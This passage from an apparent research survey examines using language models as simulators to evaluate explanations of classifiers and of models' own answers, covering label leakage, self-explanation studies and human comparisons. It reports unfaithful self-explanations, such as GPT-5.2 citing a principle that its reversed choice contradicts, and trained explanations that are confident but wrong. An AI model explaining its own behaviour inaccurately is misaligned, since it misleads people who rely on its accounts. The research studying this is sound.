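The content of the explanations made little difference either. One method explained the label "dentist" with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". Another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the label. The first explanation seems much more helpful, but the two methods had the same average score, 0.712, for a group of three medical professions. Explicitly telling the language model to reproduce the classifier's output, even where its own answer would differ, generally lowered the scores.

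The replication calls this a shortcut because the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, and the explanations changed the result only slightly. The explanations may also have contained little information. But the pattern appeared with concepts, highlighted words and written rationales, and in three of the four language models tested, so a shared flaw in the test is more likely than a separate failure of each kind of explanation. Gains were also clearest where the task was hard to solve directly, such as telling anger from annoyance. In the remaining language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the explanations had the opposite effect.

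A language model used as a simulator can give its own answer instead of predicting the other model's, as people do when they project their own answers onto a model. As with people, researchers should be able to check for this by asking the simulator for its own answer in a separate prompt.

### Explanations that give away the hidden labels

ConSim also had a version designed to block the shortcut. It replaced "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class_0" and "Class_1", so the language model could not match a biography to a profession by name and had to work out what each class meant from the examples and explanations.

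When class names are hidden, an explanation can score well just by revealing them. The replication showed this with a deliberately empty explanation, called *classes-as-concepts*, in which the only concept for each class is the class's name. When the names are visible, this amounts to explaining that the classifier answered "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon". When they are hidden, the same explanation links "Class_0" to "surgeon", so the language model can again solve the task itself. The empty explanation scored higher than every real method in all the versions with hidden names.

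This is *label leakage*, in which the explanation reveals what the labels mean but nothing about how the classifier chooses between them. Removing the class names from explanations would not be enough to prevent it, because a concept described as "teeth" identifies the dentists just as well. The problem also arises with people, since the word "surgeon" would help a person who had to sort biographies into "Class_0" and "Class_1".

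The empty explanation is therefore a useful baseline. If a real method scores no higher, its whole score could come from leakage, so the score is not evidence that the method conveyed how the classifier works. A method that scores higher must have conveyed something more, such as the kinds of surgeon the classifier mistakes for physicians.

The replication's other recommendations are to:

- include more of the classifier's mistakes, since these are where its behaviour differs from the correct answer
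- use several language models, favour the better ones and report each separately
- repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance
- choose tasks that are new, or too hard to solve from general knowledge.

All the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without first reasoning step by step. According to the replication, larger models might behave differently, though it is hard to guess how. They could be better at following an instruction to imitate a mistaken classifier, but they are also better at solving the task, which could make them more likely to do that instead.

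### Models' explanations of their own answers

Language models can also explain their own answers. Two studies from 2026, both using language models as simulators, reached conflicting conclusions about whether these *self-explanations* help predict what the model will do next.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanations of its own answers help simulators predict its answers to related questions. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions written mostly from tables of data. One question described a patient and asked whether they had heart disease. A simulator saw the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer about another patient who differed in at most two recorded features. Averaged over five simulators, self-explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on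 the model, and removed 11 to 37 per cent of their mistakes.

For 5 to 15 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five simulators into making the wrong prediction. In one of these questions, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

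Karvonen and colleagues (August 2026) found that adding a model's own explanation did not improve predictions of its behaviour across five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a line of code would produce. After the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Each simulator read the original conversation, with or without the model's explanation, and predicted whether such an edit would change the behaviour.

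Karvonen and colleagues then used the results of thousands of such investigations to train models to explain their own behavior. The new explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate than with the conversation alone. They attribute the drop to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict fairly well, so relying on wrong explanations could lower their accuracy more.

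In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as programs. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer. They then predicted the model's answer to an altered question, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it.

| Study | What the simulator predicts | Simulators | Effect of ordinary self-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
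| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Answer about a similar record | Five language models | +3.8 to +10.8 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes an unexpected behaviour | Five language models | None |
| Hong and Roth | Answer to an altered general-knowledge question | Weaker language model | About +31 points |
| | | Stronger language model | About +15 points |
| | | 28 people | +2 points |

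The first two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. A patient's record has a short list of features, so a simulator can easily apply an explanation based on age to an older patient. A long conversation contains hundreds of details that might matter, and an explanation can sound sensible but omit the one that does. Karvonen and colleagues also chose behaviours because they were unexpected, and a model is presumably least able to explain those. Their simulators also started with more information, since they saw the model's full response and not just a yes or no. Both results can be right, because self-explanations may help with a model's ordinary decisions about a few listed features but fail on its stranger behaviour, which is often what people most want explained.

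Researchers also disagree about why explanations help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such knowledge by training a model to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour, but a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. Much of what an explanation conveys may not be specific to the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, one model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18, so most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the question.

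### The gap between programs and people

Hong and Roth's results are the most direct evidence here on using language models in place of people, and they are discouraging. Explanations that raised the language models' accuracy by 15 or 31 points raised people's accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could be chance. On the questions that people answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person about 60 per cent of the time. Two predictors that were each right 61.4 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently would agree about 53 per cent of the time.

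The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The programs' figures cover explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's. The programs also seem to have been free to decline a question, whereas people had to answer every one, even if they had to guess. Before it saw explanations, the weaker program scored 40.5 per cent on one type of yes-or-no question, which is worse than guessing. If declining counted as a mistake, part of its improvement came from answering more often.

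The explanations raised people's confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant had to predict whether GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and the participant inferred that GPT-4 would. Hong and Roth use the case to illustrate explanations that are persuasive but don't determine the model's answer. The accuracy of a program used in place of people doesn't show this rise in confidence, and a person who is more confident but barely more accurate may be worse off.

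### When the simulator knows more than a person

If a language model knows everything a person knows and more, its score differs from the person's for two reasons, which have opposite effects. The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Program without explanation | Program with | Person without | Person with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier sorts concert programmes by musical period; the explanation lists typical composers | 95% | 95% | 60% | 85% |
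| A unit responds to Baroque composers; the explanation is "names of Baroque composers" | 50% | 98% | 50% | 70% |

In the example of the concert programmes, the language model can already match composers to periods, so the explanation doesn't improve its predictions. A researcher who tested only the model would reject an explanation that helps people a great deal. In the example of the unit, nobody can predict anything without the description, but applying it takes knowledge of music. A person who has heard of Bach but not Buxtehude will miss half the names. The model's score therefore makes the unit look much easier for people to predict than it is.

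The theory of usable information expresses the same point. Let $\mathcal{V}_h$ be the prediction rules that a person can use and $\mathcal{V}_p$ those that the program can use. If the program can use every rule the person can, then for any material $M$ they are both shown,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}_p}(Y\mid M)\;\le\;H_{\mathcal{V}_h}(Y\mid M).$$

The program is left with no more uncertainty than the person, whether or not $M$ includes the explanation, so a better-informed program sets a ceiling on what people can achieve. But most studies of explanations report the gain, which is the difference between the uncertainty without the explanation and the uncertainty with it. The program's gain can be larger or smaller than the person's, even though the program has no more uncertainty in either case.

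The ceiling holds only if the program makes the best use of the information it has, and the simulators in the ConSim replication did not. A low score from a language model may mean that the information is missing, that the model failed to use it, or that the model's usual tendencies interfered. A low score from an agent trained from scratch is easier to interpret. The agent has no general knowledge that could make an explanation redundant, so if it gains nothing after plenty of training, the explanation probably contained little for it to learn. Its high scores are a less reliable guide to what people could do, because it can use patterns across a thousand records that no person would notice.

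Hong and Roth's results suggest that using a less capable language model would not fix the mismatch, since the weaker model's gain was further from people's than the stronger model's. Lowering a model's overall capability does not make it behave like a person, because it can be worse than people at some things and still better at others. A small language model lacks some of a person's common sense but can consult 20 examples at once without forgetting any, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering 16.

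Different simulators also give conflicting results. Llama-3.1-8B reversed the pattern found in three other models, and the trained self-explanations helped weak simulators but harmed strong ones. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared a prompted language model with a small model trained on explanations, and found that their rankings of highlighted-evidence explanations were weakly related or even opposite. When two simulators give opposite results on whether an explanation helps, at least one doesn't match people, and we can't tell which from their scores alone.

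### Screening with programs and confirming with people

Programs still have a more modest use: they can find large differences between explanations with little effort, and people can then test the few that matter. Chen and colleagues proposed SimEvals for this purpose. Their results support it, because the large gaps between agents were in the right direction on all three tasks.

The screening stage should include the no-explanation baseline, the leakage baseline and several simulators. It also helps to look separately at questions on which the simulator was unsure without the explanation, because those leave room for improvement. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools for reading a model's activations, including descriptions of SAE latents, and found that they did not improve the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8 or of models from two other companies. In a further test on a model that reasons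 before answering, they kept only the 65 per cent of questions on which the simulator had been unsure, and the tools still did not help. This makes it less likely that the tools failed only because the simulator could already predict the answers, though a description might still help a person by stating something that Opus could infer from the text.

The study with people should include one or two explanations that the language models screened out, as well as those they selected. Otherwise, the researcher won't discover if the screening removed a useful explanation, like the list of composers. The researcher should also fix the rule for choosing which explanations to include before seeing the human results.

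For a large set of units, a language model can simulate all of them while people simulate only a sample. Suppose the language model simulates 10,000 units and is right 82 per cent of the time. People then simulate a random 200 of those units and score 9 points lower than the language model did on the same 200. The estimate of people's accuracy across all 10,000 is 73 per cent. This estimate is more precise than one from the 200 human scores alone only if the gap between the human and language model scores varies less from unit to unit than the human scores do. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. At 0.74, the figure Jin and colleagues found for SAE latents, people would need to simulate about half as many units for the same precision. At 0.3, using the language model's scores would make the estimate less precise.

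A study can leave people out when the intended user is a program. If a language model will read descriptions of units to monitor another model, that language model belongs in the population $\mathcal{P}$, and the study should measure its score. The report should state that the result is about simulatability by that program.
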